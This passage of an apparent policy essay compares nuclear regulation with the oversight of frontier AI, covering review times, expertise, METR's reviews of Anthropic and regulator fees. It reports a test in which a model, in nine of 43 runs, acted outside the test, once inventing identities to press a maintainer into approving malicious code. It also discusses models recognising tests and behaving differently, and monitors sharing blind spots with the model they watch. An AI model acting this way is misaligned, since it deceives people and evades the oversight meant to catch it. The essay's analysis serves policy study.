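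The NRC now wants to rely on this stability even more. Its July 2026 licensing proposal would let companies use risk calculations to show that a change to a plant adds no more than minimal danger. It would also double licence renewals to 40 years and extend licences for manufacturing reactors from at most 15 years to 40. In September the agency proposed removing the expiry date from standard design approvals (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). An approval without an expiry date makes sense only if the evidence behind it will still hold decades later.

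An AI developer could draw a similar tree in which a model attempts something harmful, an automated monitor misses it, the employee in charge does not notice, and the access controls fail to stop it. The probabilities are hard to estimate. The data on the monitor's miss rate may come from an earlier model that behaved differently. The monitor may also be closely related to the model it watches and share its blind spots. The chance that the model and the monitor fail together would then dominate the result, as the chance of joint failure does with the generators, but the developer would have no long record from which to estimate it.

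### What experience alone can prove

Operating experience by itself cannot show that accidents are as rare as the NRC's benchmark requires. Suppose each reactor has the same constant accident rate, λ, per year. The probability of seeing no accidents in n reactor-years is then e^(−λn). To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, a statistician asks which value of λ would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

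e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand reactor-years without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Showing that it is probably below 1 per 10,000 takes about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The 94 American reactors would take about 320 years to accumulate that many, and the world's roughly 440 reactors would take almost 70.

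Five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark. The figure is crude because it mixes old and new designs from several countries and counts the three Fukushima reactors separately, although one tsunami led to all three cases. Still, it is a reason to distrust calculations that put accidents at once in a million years. Because accidents are rare, engineers doing risk assessments estimate their probability from smaller failures that they can count, but this method misses any sequence of failures that nobody thought to include.

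AI companies can collect far more data on ordinary failures than reactor operators can, and collect it faster. If a service handles a billion conversations a day and a particular visible error does not appear in one day, the same formula puts the error's rate below about 3 in a billion conversations.

The advantage mostly disappears for rare situations. Suppose the regulator worries about how the model responds when a user with real laboratory skills asks for help with a nerve agent, and only one conversation in 10 million is like this. The billion conversations would include about 100 of them. Even if the model refused every time, the upper bound on its failure rate in those cases would still be about 3%, and a determined user could try again the next day.

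The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for wording that makes the model fail, so the failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to the failure rate under attack. A model that can detect a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. A pump cannot detect a test, although the people who maintain it may take more care when an inspector is watching.

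Replacing models also makes it harder to estimate catastrophic risks from operating experience. If ten developers each ran one leading model all year, they would accumulate ten model-years annually and need 3,000 years to reach 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Even that is an underestimate, because it counts different models as if they were the same.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, for requiring acceptable risk without a measurable definition of it. To supply the missing numbers, it proposes certifying AI systems statistically against risk thresholds set in advance. The approach is promising for a system with one stable job, such as reading chest X-rays, because a regulator can sample real cases and count the errors. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model. The paper concedes that no finite set of tests can guarantee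 behaviour in all the conditions of real use.

### Checking a trained model against a specification

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) identifies a deeper obstacle than the shortage of data. In conventional regulation, an expert agency writes a rule, engineers design a machine to meet it, and inspectors compare the machine with the design. This does not work for systems trained by deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Engineers choose the training data and the goal of training, but nobody designs the behaviour that emerges, so inspectors have no blueprint to compare with the rule.

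Judge and his co-authors do not want to abandon the expert agency, which they think has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They want governments to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into designs that engineers could prove safe. They expect effective regulation to need five things:

- one body with consolidated authority;
- licensing;
- compulsory disclosure of training data and modelling methods;
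- formal verification of a system's behaviour;
- the ability to intervene rapidly.

Consolidated authority and licensing come directly from nuclear regulation. Disclosure would help a regulator find careless work, much as a steelmaker's records help a nuclear inspector, but knowing what went into a model is not enough to predict everything it will do. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system always has a stated property, would give the regulator a firmer standard than a temperature limit. But if today's models cannot be checked against a specification, verification has to wait for the safer designs. Until then, the regulator would have to rely mainly on containment and rapid intervention, which are of little use once copies of a model are on private machines.

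The argument is persuasive about general-purpose models, but incomplete understanding of a system does not always rule out approving it. Regulators approve medicines whose workings are partly unknown, because trials show their effects in patients. A trained model is also fixed, so testers can examine it repeatedly. AI is harder to test because its uses are more varied. A drug trial measures a few effects in people who resemble the later patients, while users of a general-purpose model will give it tasks that no tester imagined.

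Governments have published one kind of numerical threshold for AI, based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that they use computing as a proxy for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047. Such a threshold protects officials from some pressure, since they do not have to decide case by case which companies to examine, but it does not measure whether a model is safe. Unlike a radiation limit, it is also meant to rise over time so that it covers only the largest models.

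The decision about safety still rests on written argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected to the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a survey about model use that Anthropic included as evidence. People also tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Whoever runs the tests, an official who had to accept or reject this case would have no numerical limit to apply, such as the 2,200°F limit in nuclear regulation.

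Some rules for AI companies could be nearly as firm as nuclear ones. Belfield cites a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, that sets out five levels of security for protecting a model's parameters from theft. As of 2024, he wrote, no company had reached the third level. A regulator could require a certain level, or set a deadline for reporting incidents, without rewriting the rule for every new model. It could then base decisions about security and reporting on fixed standards, but decisions about a model's behaviour would still depend on judgement.

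### Review times and model releases

Reviews of new reactor designs routinely take more than three years, according to Dave and colleagues at two American national laboratories. In their reconstruction, a typical review takes 42 months and costs $89 million.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the NRC to set much shorter deadlines. The agency must decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, and on one to keep an existing reactor running within a year. The deadlines pause only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees.

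Reviews have already become faster. The NRC (2026) reports that it approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 2026 after a 14-month review. In November it issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical plant in Texas, a project of Dow and X-energy. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that it had kept to an 18-month schedule, although about 19 months had passed since the application. Dow will need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel, and it expects to start the reactors early in the next decade.

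The agency has also shortened its hearings for people who object to a licence. These often took years, partly because they waited for the staff's technical review to finish. Under a rule from October 2026, they will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, and most should end in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). By contrast, the main changes that gHale lists from the proposed overhaul of September 2026 would save time by reducing what companies must do, not by setting deadlines. They include less routine reporting, more flexible control-room staffing and earthquake rules that vary with the risk.

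Compared with AI development, even the fast versions are slow:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Typical recent reactor review (Dave and colleagues) | 42 months |
| Decision on a new reactor, maximum under Executive Order 14300 | 18 months |
| Clinch River construction permit | 14 months |
| Decision on continued operation, maximum under the order | 12 months |
| Most contested hearings under the new rule | about 12 months |
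| Doubling of the length of task that AI can complete, since 2023 | about 4 months |

The last row comes from METR, which estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For progress since 2023, a summary on the forum LessWrong, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, gives a shorter doubling time of 131 days. It lists Claude Opus 4.5, the best model measured at that point, at 5 hours 20 minutes.

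If that pace continued through an 18-month review, the length would grow about 18-fold, to nearly 100 hours. At the older, slower pace, it would still grow sevenfold. These figures are rough because METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and because the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later. At that interval, a developer would release seven more models before an 18-month review of the first one ended.

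Even with faster paperwork, reviews like those for nuclear reactors would be far too slow for AI models, whose capabilities can change within months. Dave and colleagues propose that AI agents for the NRC and the applicant exchange questions and answers directly, while people make the important safety decisions. They project that this would cut a review from 42 months to 15, which would be a great improvement for reactors.

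An AI regulator would therefore have to spend most of its time on things that change more slowly than models, such as a company's security, testing methods and rules for deciding when to stop. It could then check each model briefly. Belfield suggests starting before training, by requiring developers to submit a structured argument that the planned run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases for nuclear plants. In 2024 he expected each leading company to do only one or two of the largest training runs a year, each lasting months. That would give the regulator some time to prepare, but smaller improvements between runs could still change what a model can do.

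The deadlines also create a danger. A regulator that still has doubts in the seventeenth month must either refuse a licence that might be justified or grant one that might not be. The order requires only a decision, not approval, but officials will find it harder to refuse an important project than to ask for more time.

### The early AEC as a closer comparison

Nuclear technology has not always been stable. In 1963 the largest operating American power reactors produced less than 300 megawatts. By 1966 utilities were ordering reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, though no one had yet run a reactor half that size. Manufacturers extrapolated from small designs, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to judge the larger ones with little experience.

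Larger reactors changed the safety problem because, if one lost its cooling, the melting fuel might break through the containment, the strong building that surrounds the reactor. Safety came to depend on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a broken pipe in a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Much of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too small to prove that a real system would fail, but the result showed that the calculations behind existing licences were less reliable than the AEC had assumed.

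The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and held hearings on them from January 1972 to July 1973. The record ran to more than 20,000 pages. Some of the government's own specialists testified that they doubted the evidence. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the rules and lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the fuel's metal tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. That limit now helps NRC engineers resist pressure, but the AEC set it after a bitter public dispute, when it had already licensed dozens of reactors.

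Risk assessment came later still. In 1975 the NRC published the first full study of reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Outside reviewers praised its method in 1978 but found that it greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, human error turned a minor fault at Three Mile Island into a serious accident, of a kind the study had treated as important. The NRC did not adopt general safety goals until 1986, almost thirty years after the first American commercial plant opened.

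An AI regulator today would be in a position more like the AEC's in the 1960s than the NRC's now. Developers are scaling up faster than testers can collect evidence, and specialists disagree about what the tests mean. AI is also scaling much faster than reactors did. Reactors grew roughly fivefold over several years, whereas Belfield notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, released four years earlier.

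Experiments helped end the nuclear dispute by showing how water cools hot fuel, and the results remained valid for later reactors of the same general type. It is unclear whether AI has any questions for which a careful answer about one model would still hold for its successors.

Even within nuclear power, rules written for one type of reactor fitted others badly. The older licensing rules assumed a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel. In 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a set of rules that can apply to any type of reactor. Congress had asked for such rules in a January 2019 law, and the NRC took seven years to write them, even though scientists already understood the basic physics of these reactors.

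The AEC's staff lacked firm standards and had to rely on judgement, while their own agency was promoting the industry as well as regulating it. If firm standards for AI are not possible soon, it becomes more important that its regulator has safety as its only mandate, because officials who must use judgement need more protection from people who want a particular result.

### The charge of overregulation

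Critics of the NRC think it has made the opposite mistake. According to Executive Order 14300, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Since 1978 it has authorised far fewer, and only two have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this to the NRC guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides. Nieh now similarly complains of "unnecessary conservatism" in the rules, and the agency estimates that its July 2026 licensing proposal could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

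NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work to complete its application for regulatory approval of its reactor design. A small company with a better reactor might never be able to afford that, and the public would not know what it had missed.

But the order's figures are poor evidence that the NRC was the main obstacle. Only two of the reactors the NRC authorised after 1978 entered service, so permission was not enough to get them built. Utilities had also begun cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. NuScale caused part of its delay by redesigning emergency cooling valves during the review, so both sides had to repeat work. The NRC approved the design, but NuScale and a group of western utilities cancelled the first planned plant in 2023 after its expected costs rose.

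The latest permits show the same pattern. Dow received its permit for the Texas reactors earlier than X-energy had expected, but has not decided whether to build them. Young writes in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (2026) that the new permits have raised hopes for a revival, but costs remain high.

Approving too early is also expensive. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been operating commercially for only three months before the accident. The NRC afterward ordered changes at other plants, including some still under construction, where changes are especially costly. The cleanup at Three Mile Island itself took about 14 years and cost around $1 billion. Many of the changes at other plants were necessary because the AEC had licensed large reactors before it had good evidence about them. Critics reasonably complain about late design changes, and Executive Order 14300 directs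 the NRC to restrict them, but a stricter review at the start might have reduced the later disruption.

Delay reduces the value of an AI model proportionally more than that of a reactor. A reactor that opens a year late can still run for 60 years, but a model that a competitor overtakes in ten weeks may be nearly worthless after a three-month review. A mistaken approval does less damage if the model runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it within hours, although it cannot undo a cyberattack that has already happened. The developer cannot recall published weights. A regulator could therefore approve a hosted model quickly and provisionally, but demand much stronger evidence before allowing the developer to publish its weights.

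## Expertise that sits inside the regulated firms

A regulator that demands stronger evidence needs staff who can recognise it. Suppose a company calculates that a new reactor will have a serious accident once in a million years. If the regulator's engineers can redo the calculation with their own software and assumptions, they may get a figure of once in 20,000 years. If they cannot, they must either accept the company's figure or reject it without a technical reason, which is hard to defend to a court or a minister. In that case the regulator would still be independent in law, but it would depend on the company's analysts for most of its decisions.

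### Where nuclear regulators find engineers

The NRC gets much of its expertise from other parts of the government. The US Navy has trained reactor operators since the 1950s, and many of them later joined the civilian regulator. The Department of Energy's national laboratories supply specialists and test facilities under contract. One of them, Sandia, wrote the NRC a program called MELCOR that simulates what happens when a reactor core melts. The agency's staff can use it to check an applicant's analysis without relying on the applicant's software.

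France long kept many of its nuclear safety experts in a separate public institute that advised the regulator, but merged the two in January 2025. Critics of the merger feared that experts would find it harder to disagree with a decision once they worked for the people making it.

At the start of 2025 the NRC had about 2,800 employees, or 30 for each operating reactor, though many of them work on fuel, waste or medical uses of radiation. By early 2026 the news organisation ProPublica had counted more than 400 departures since President Trump took office, with heavy losses among reactor safety staff and people who had served ten years or more. The agency hired about 60 people in the first year of the new administration, down from nearly 350 the year before. Executive Order 14300 directed it to plan staff cuts but allowed some teams, such as those licensing new reactors, to grow. Congress,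 by contrast, had made recruitment easier in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which let the NRC hire some specialists directly and pay them more.

A large pool of engineers outside the industry makes it possible for a regulator to hire its own experts, but the government may not pay for them.

### Japan's dependence on its largest utility

A Japanese parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). The inquiry found that the regulators lacked the expertise to supervise TEPCO, which used its greater knowledge to delay or weaken new rules.

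For example, in the early 1990s Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electric power, because it was unlikely. The commission then asked the operators to write the justification for its decision. In 2011, a long loss of power at Fukushima led to three meltdowns.

The regulators also learned important facts late. In 2008 TEPCO's staff estimated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, nearly three times the height the company had planned for. TEPCO gave the main regulator this figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

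The inquiry doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and better engineers might also have given in to pressure from the ministry. Officials also moved between posts every few years, as is usual in the Japanese civil service, so few had time to become specialists. The reforms addressed both problems. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened outside the ministry in 2012 and absorbed a technical support organisation in 2014, which added several hundred specialists.

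Japan could make this repair quickly because the knowledge already existed outside TEPCO, in universities, public laboratories and foreign regulators. Much of the equivalent knowledge about frontier AI exists only inside the companies that develop it.

### Staff, pay and computers at the AI bodies

Three public bodies do most of the official testing or oversight of advanced models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. All three are much smaller than the NRC or a large developer.

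| Organisation | People | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, early 2025 | about 2,800 | Mostly federal pay scales |
| UK AISI, 2025 | more than 100 technical staff | Up to about £145,000 ($190,000) |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | about 125, many of them not technical | From roughly €4,000 a month for contract specialists |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 4,000 | Average stock award of about $1.5 million, on top of salary |

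UK AISI had about £66 million a year to spend in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the full $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and nothing else. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year.

Matching the developers' pay would be less expensive than these figures suggest. Paying 100 specialists $1.5 million each would cost $150 million a year, about twice UK AISI's whole budget but less than a sixth of what the NRC spends. The harder problem is political, because few governments will pay a tester several times as much as the head of the agency. Some specialists will also work for less. UK AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and other senior staff from OpenAI, on public salaries.

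The gap in computing power is wider. UK AISI shares Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, with academic researchers. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips, about 180 times as many, though the chips differ and the comparison is rough. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it. But no AI regulator could retrain a leading model to check how the developer made it, whereas a nuclear regulator can rerun a company's accident simulation on its own machines.

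Public testers also depend on developers for access to the models. Rost (2026) compares six systems of AI oversight in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and points out that companies give UK AISI access voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. The institute cannot compel disclosure or stop a release, and nobody has to tell Parliament if a company refuses access.

Companies that cooperate can give a public body deep access to their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the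 test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the model invented identities to press a volunteer who maintains real software into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, and no longer allows internet access by default. Its testers had enough access to discover this behaviour but had not prepared for it, so a public body with deep access also needs staff who can use that access safely.

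### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR found Anthropic's February case on automated research inadequate, then examined the company several more times in 2026, with increasing access. Its work is the best test so far of what outside experts can learn from an AI developer.

METR's review of the February report had already shown the value of seeing the underlying evidence. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. It also objected that the company had considered only the full automation of research and overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, and it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

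In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also included examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

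METR had much broader access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data about training such as the amount of computing used, and internal forecasts, and they interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

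Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

METR also checked Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had described the speed-up from AI as substantial, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was literally consistent with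 the private estimate, so only someone with the private version could have seen how close the estimate was to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

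| METR's work | Evidence it saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Study of research speed, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Automated research review, November 5 | Private risk report and other internal data | Could redact non-public information |

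Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a method that speeds up one company would probably speed up its rivals. But the redactions leave the public unable to check the most important part of the argument. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the study and endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

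Secrecy would do less damage if the evaluator were a regulator. The NRC also keeps some company secrets and security details from the public, but its staff can read them and act on what they find. METR could publish a warning but could not order anything. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models. An inspector with legal powers could have completed that check without the company's agreement.

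METR's effort was also modest, at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about 1,100 hours, spent almost entirely on one question. A typical nuclear site will receive slightly more hours of routine inspection than that each year, even after the cuts of 2026.

### Shortages of people, access and method

AI overseers lack people, access and scientific methods, and fixing one shortage does little for the others. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR, arguing that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

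The most visible problem is the shortage of people. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands (Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Public bodies also draw on the same small group. METR works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, so the combined headcount of these organisations overstates how many separate opinions a government can get. Higher pay and faster hiring would help soon. Publicly funded research laboratories would take years but would help more, because they could train specialists who had never worked for a developer, as the navy did for nuclear power.

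Access needs legislation, or at least terms that a company cannot change alone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Under the terms described in Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026), six researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms are much better than those of the October review. But the categories include details of how the company builds its models, so Anthropic could still redact some of the evidence most relevant to how fast the models are improving.

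The November study showed the effect of access to internal data, because capable people without it had predicted too small a speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Good staff and good access did not settle what the data meant. In METR's main analysis, a combined score from many tests had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Under other reasonable assumptions the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole may have sped up by less, because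 an engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run. The employees also disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field lacks settled ways to measure whether a powerful system might undermine human control. Cotra calls the science "nascent" and warns that good scores may only show that training taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

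The remedy here is research, and much of it has to be public so that other scientists can find the mistakes. A law that gave a regulator every file at Anthropic would not produce a better test. It might make the regulator overconfident, since officials can mistake a great deal of information for an answer.

### Whether inspectors must match what they inspect

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. On this view, a government that paid enough and had a legal right to the evidence could oversee a developer as well as the NRC oversees a utility.

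Rost argues that money and access cannot fully close the gap. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges, measure uranium or find traces of it on a surface without being as capable as the people who built the plant. Rost thinks checking an AI system's abilities is different. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test cannot prove that the model lacks it, because a better question or better tools might have drawn it out. Some models can also recognise tests, with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and behave differently during them. Full access to a model's parameters and training records would not remove that problem.

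A companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), extends the argument to institutions in general. It contends that theories of government assume overseers can independently judge those they oversee. Courts, legislatures and expert agencies are supposed to check one another, but if none of them can understand a system far more capable than people, those checks could all fail together.

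The contrast between AI and nuclear inspection is overstated for power plants. Inspectors count centrifuges to look for secret weapons work. The NRC, which regulates US power reactors, cannot directly measure the chance of an accident and has to infer it from other evidence, as an AI regulator would.

An inspector can also check some things without being as capable as the AI system. A person who could never write hacking software can see that it broke into a locked computer. Whatever a company's models are capable of, inspectors can verify that the company limits what the models may access, keeps complete logs and investigates alerts. They could also use other AI models to search for hidden abilities, although they would probably have to get those models from the companies they regulate.

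None of this solves the problem of a model that hides an ability from everyone, including its developer. Japan's regulators depended on TEPCO because TEPCO knew more than they did. If, instead, neither the regulator nor the developer knows whether a model is safe, the regulator does not have to defer to the developer. It can put the burden of proof on the applicant, as nuclear regulators do, and refuse permission until the evidence improves. Without better methods of assessing safety, however, it might have to refuse every sufficiently capable model, and few governments would let it.

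Rost presents these conclusions as hypotheses. They rest on one person's ratings of six arrangements, and the systems that oversee the most capable AI are also the newest and legally weakest. UK AISI's dependence on voluntary access, for example, is a choice that Parliament could reverse. In the November study, outsiders learned a great deal once they saw the data, which supports the optimistic view on access, but they could not turn it into a precise answer, which supports Rost's view on method.

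### Moving between regulator and industry

When companies hold most of the expertise, a regulator has to hire some of their former employees, and some of its own staff will later leave to work for the companies. Former developers bring skills that universities don't teach, such as knowing where a company keeps its unfavorable results and which reassuring charts to distrust. But this movement of staff can also lead to regulatory capture, because an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to treat it leniently.

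Nuclear regulators have had this problem too. In 2011 Japan's industry ministry reported that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs with electricity companies over the previous 50 years. The 2012 reforms restricted staff of the new regulator from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, since an official who expects to go back may try not to offend future colleagues. In the United States, the NRC's inspector general criticised a commissioner, who left in 2007, for voting on matters that could affect companies he had approached about work. Federal law requires officials to withdraw from decisions about a company once they begin discussing a job there, and limits how they can contact their old agency on its behalf after they leave.

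Similar conflicts have already arisen in AI testing. During the November study, a METR team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work, roughly as a well-run regulator would. In 2025 Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic.

Gyges considers METR too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic could end that access, and METR admits that criticising redactions might cost it future access. These are real weaknesses, but Gyges overstates them by treating METR's scrutiny as worthless. METR found fault with Anthropic's arguments in all three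 of its 2026 reviews of the company's risk reports. The ties might still have softened conclusions that readers cannot check, which is a reason to want a second evaluator with different connections.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture adds people from outside METR's circle, but being paid by Anthropic gives it a conflict of interest that METR avoids.

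The nuclear rules on changing jobs could be applied to AI, but they would have greater drawbacks. Developers pay staff partly in shares, so a recruit from industry may own a large stake in a company that the agency regulates. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but someone who leaves a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. A regulator could keep such recruits off work involving their former employer, but with ten or fewer large developers to regulate, it would lose their help with the company they know best.

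Waiting periods are expensive for officials too. Someone who earns $190,000 and must wait a year before taking a job worth $1.5 million gives up more than a million dollars. By the end of that year, much of what they know about current models will be out of date. A government could pay people during the wait, or bar them only from the companies they personally supervised. Without either measure, a strict rule against capture would discourage many of the people who could make the regulator less dependent on the companies from working there.

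## Fees from the regulated firms

A regulator that competes with AI companies for specialists needs a large and dependable income. Charging the companies is one way to get it, and American reactor owners already pay for most of the NRC's budget. These fees give the owners little leverage to capture the agency, because they cannot refuse to pay or choose another regulator.

### How the NRC collects its money

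Each year Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the agency then works out how to get most of it back. A 2019 law requires it to recover roughly its whole budget, except for certain work that Congress thinks licensees should not pay for, such as overseeing state regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures:

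| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Budget set by Congress | $971.5 million |
| Work excluded from fees | $152.6 million |
| Total to recover in fees | $818.8 million |
| Part recovered through charges for specific services | $188.2 million |
| Part recovered through annual fees | $630.6 million |

The service charges cover reviews and inspections and are mostly hourly. The hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in 2026. At that rate, the 1,245 hours of routine inspection that a typical site will receive each year would cost about $420,000.

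Annual fees make up the rest. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, each operating reactor owes $5,554,000 for 2026, or $5,879,000 with the fee for storing spent fuel. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Adjusts Fees, With Discounts for Reactor Developers* gives the combined fee for 2025 as $5,645,000. At the 2026 rate, the 94 reactors pay about $550 million, more than half of the NRC's budget.

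Annual fees make up any shortfall in service charges, so fewer inspection hours do not automatically save the industry money. Between the 2025 and 2026 rules, expected service charges fell by $17 million while annual fees rose by $27 million. The new rule also caps the charge for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, as Executive Order 14300 required. The NRC will still have to pay for staff hours beyond the cap, and other licensees will probably cover that cost unless Congress excludes it from the fees.

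### What fees protect against

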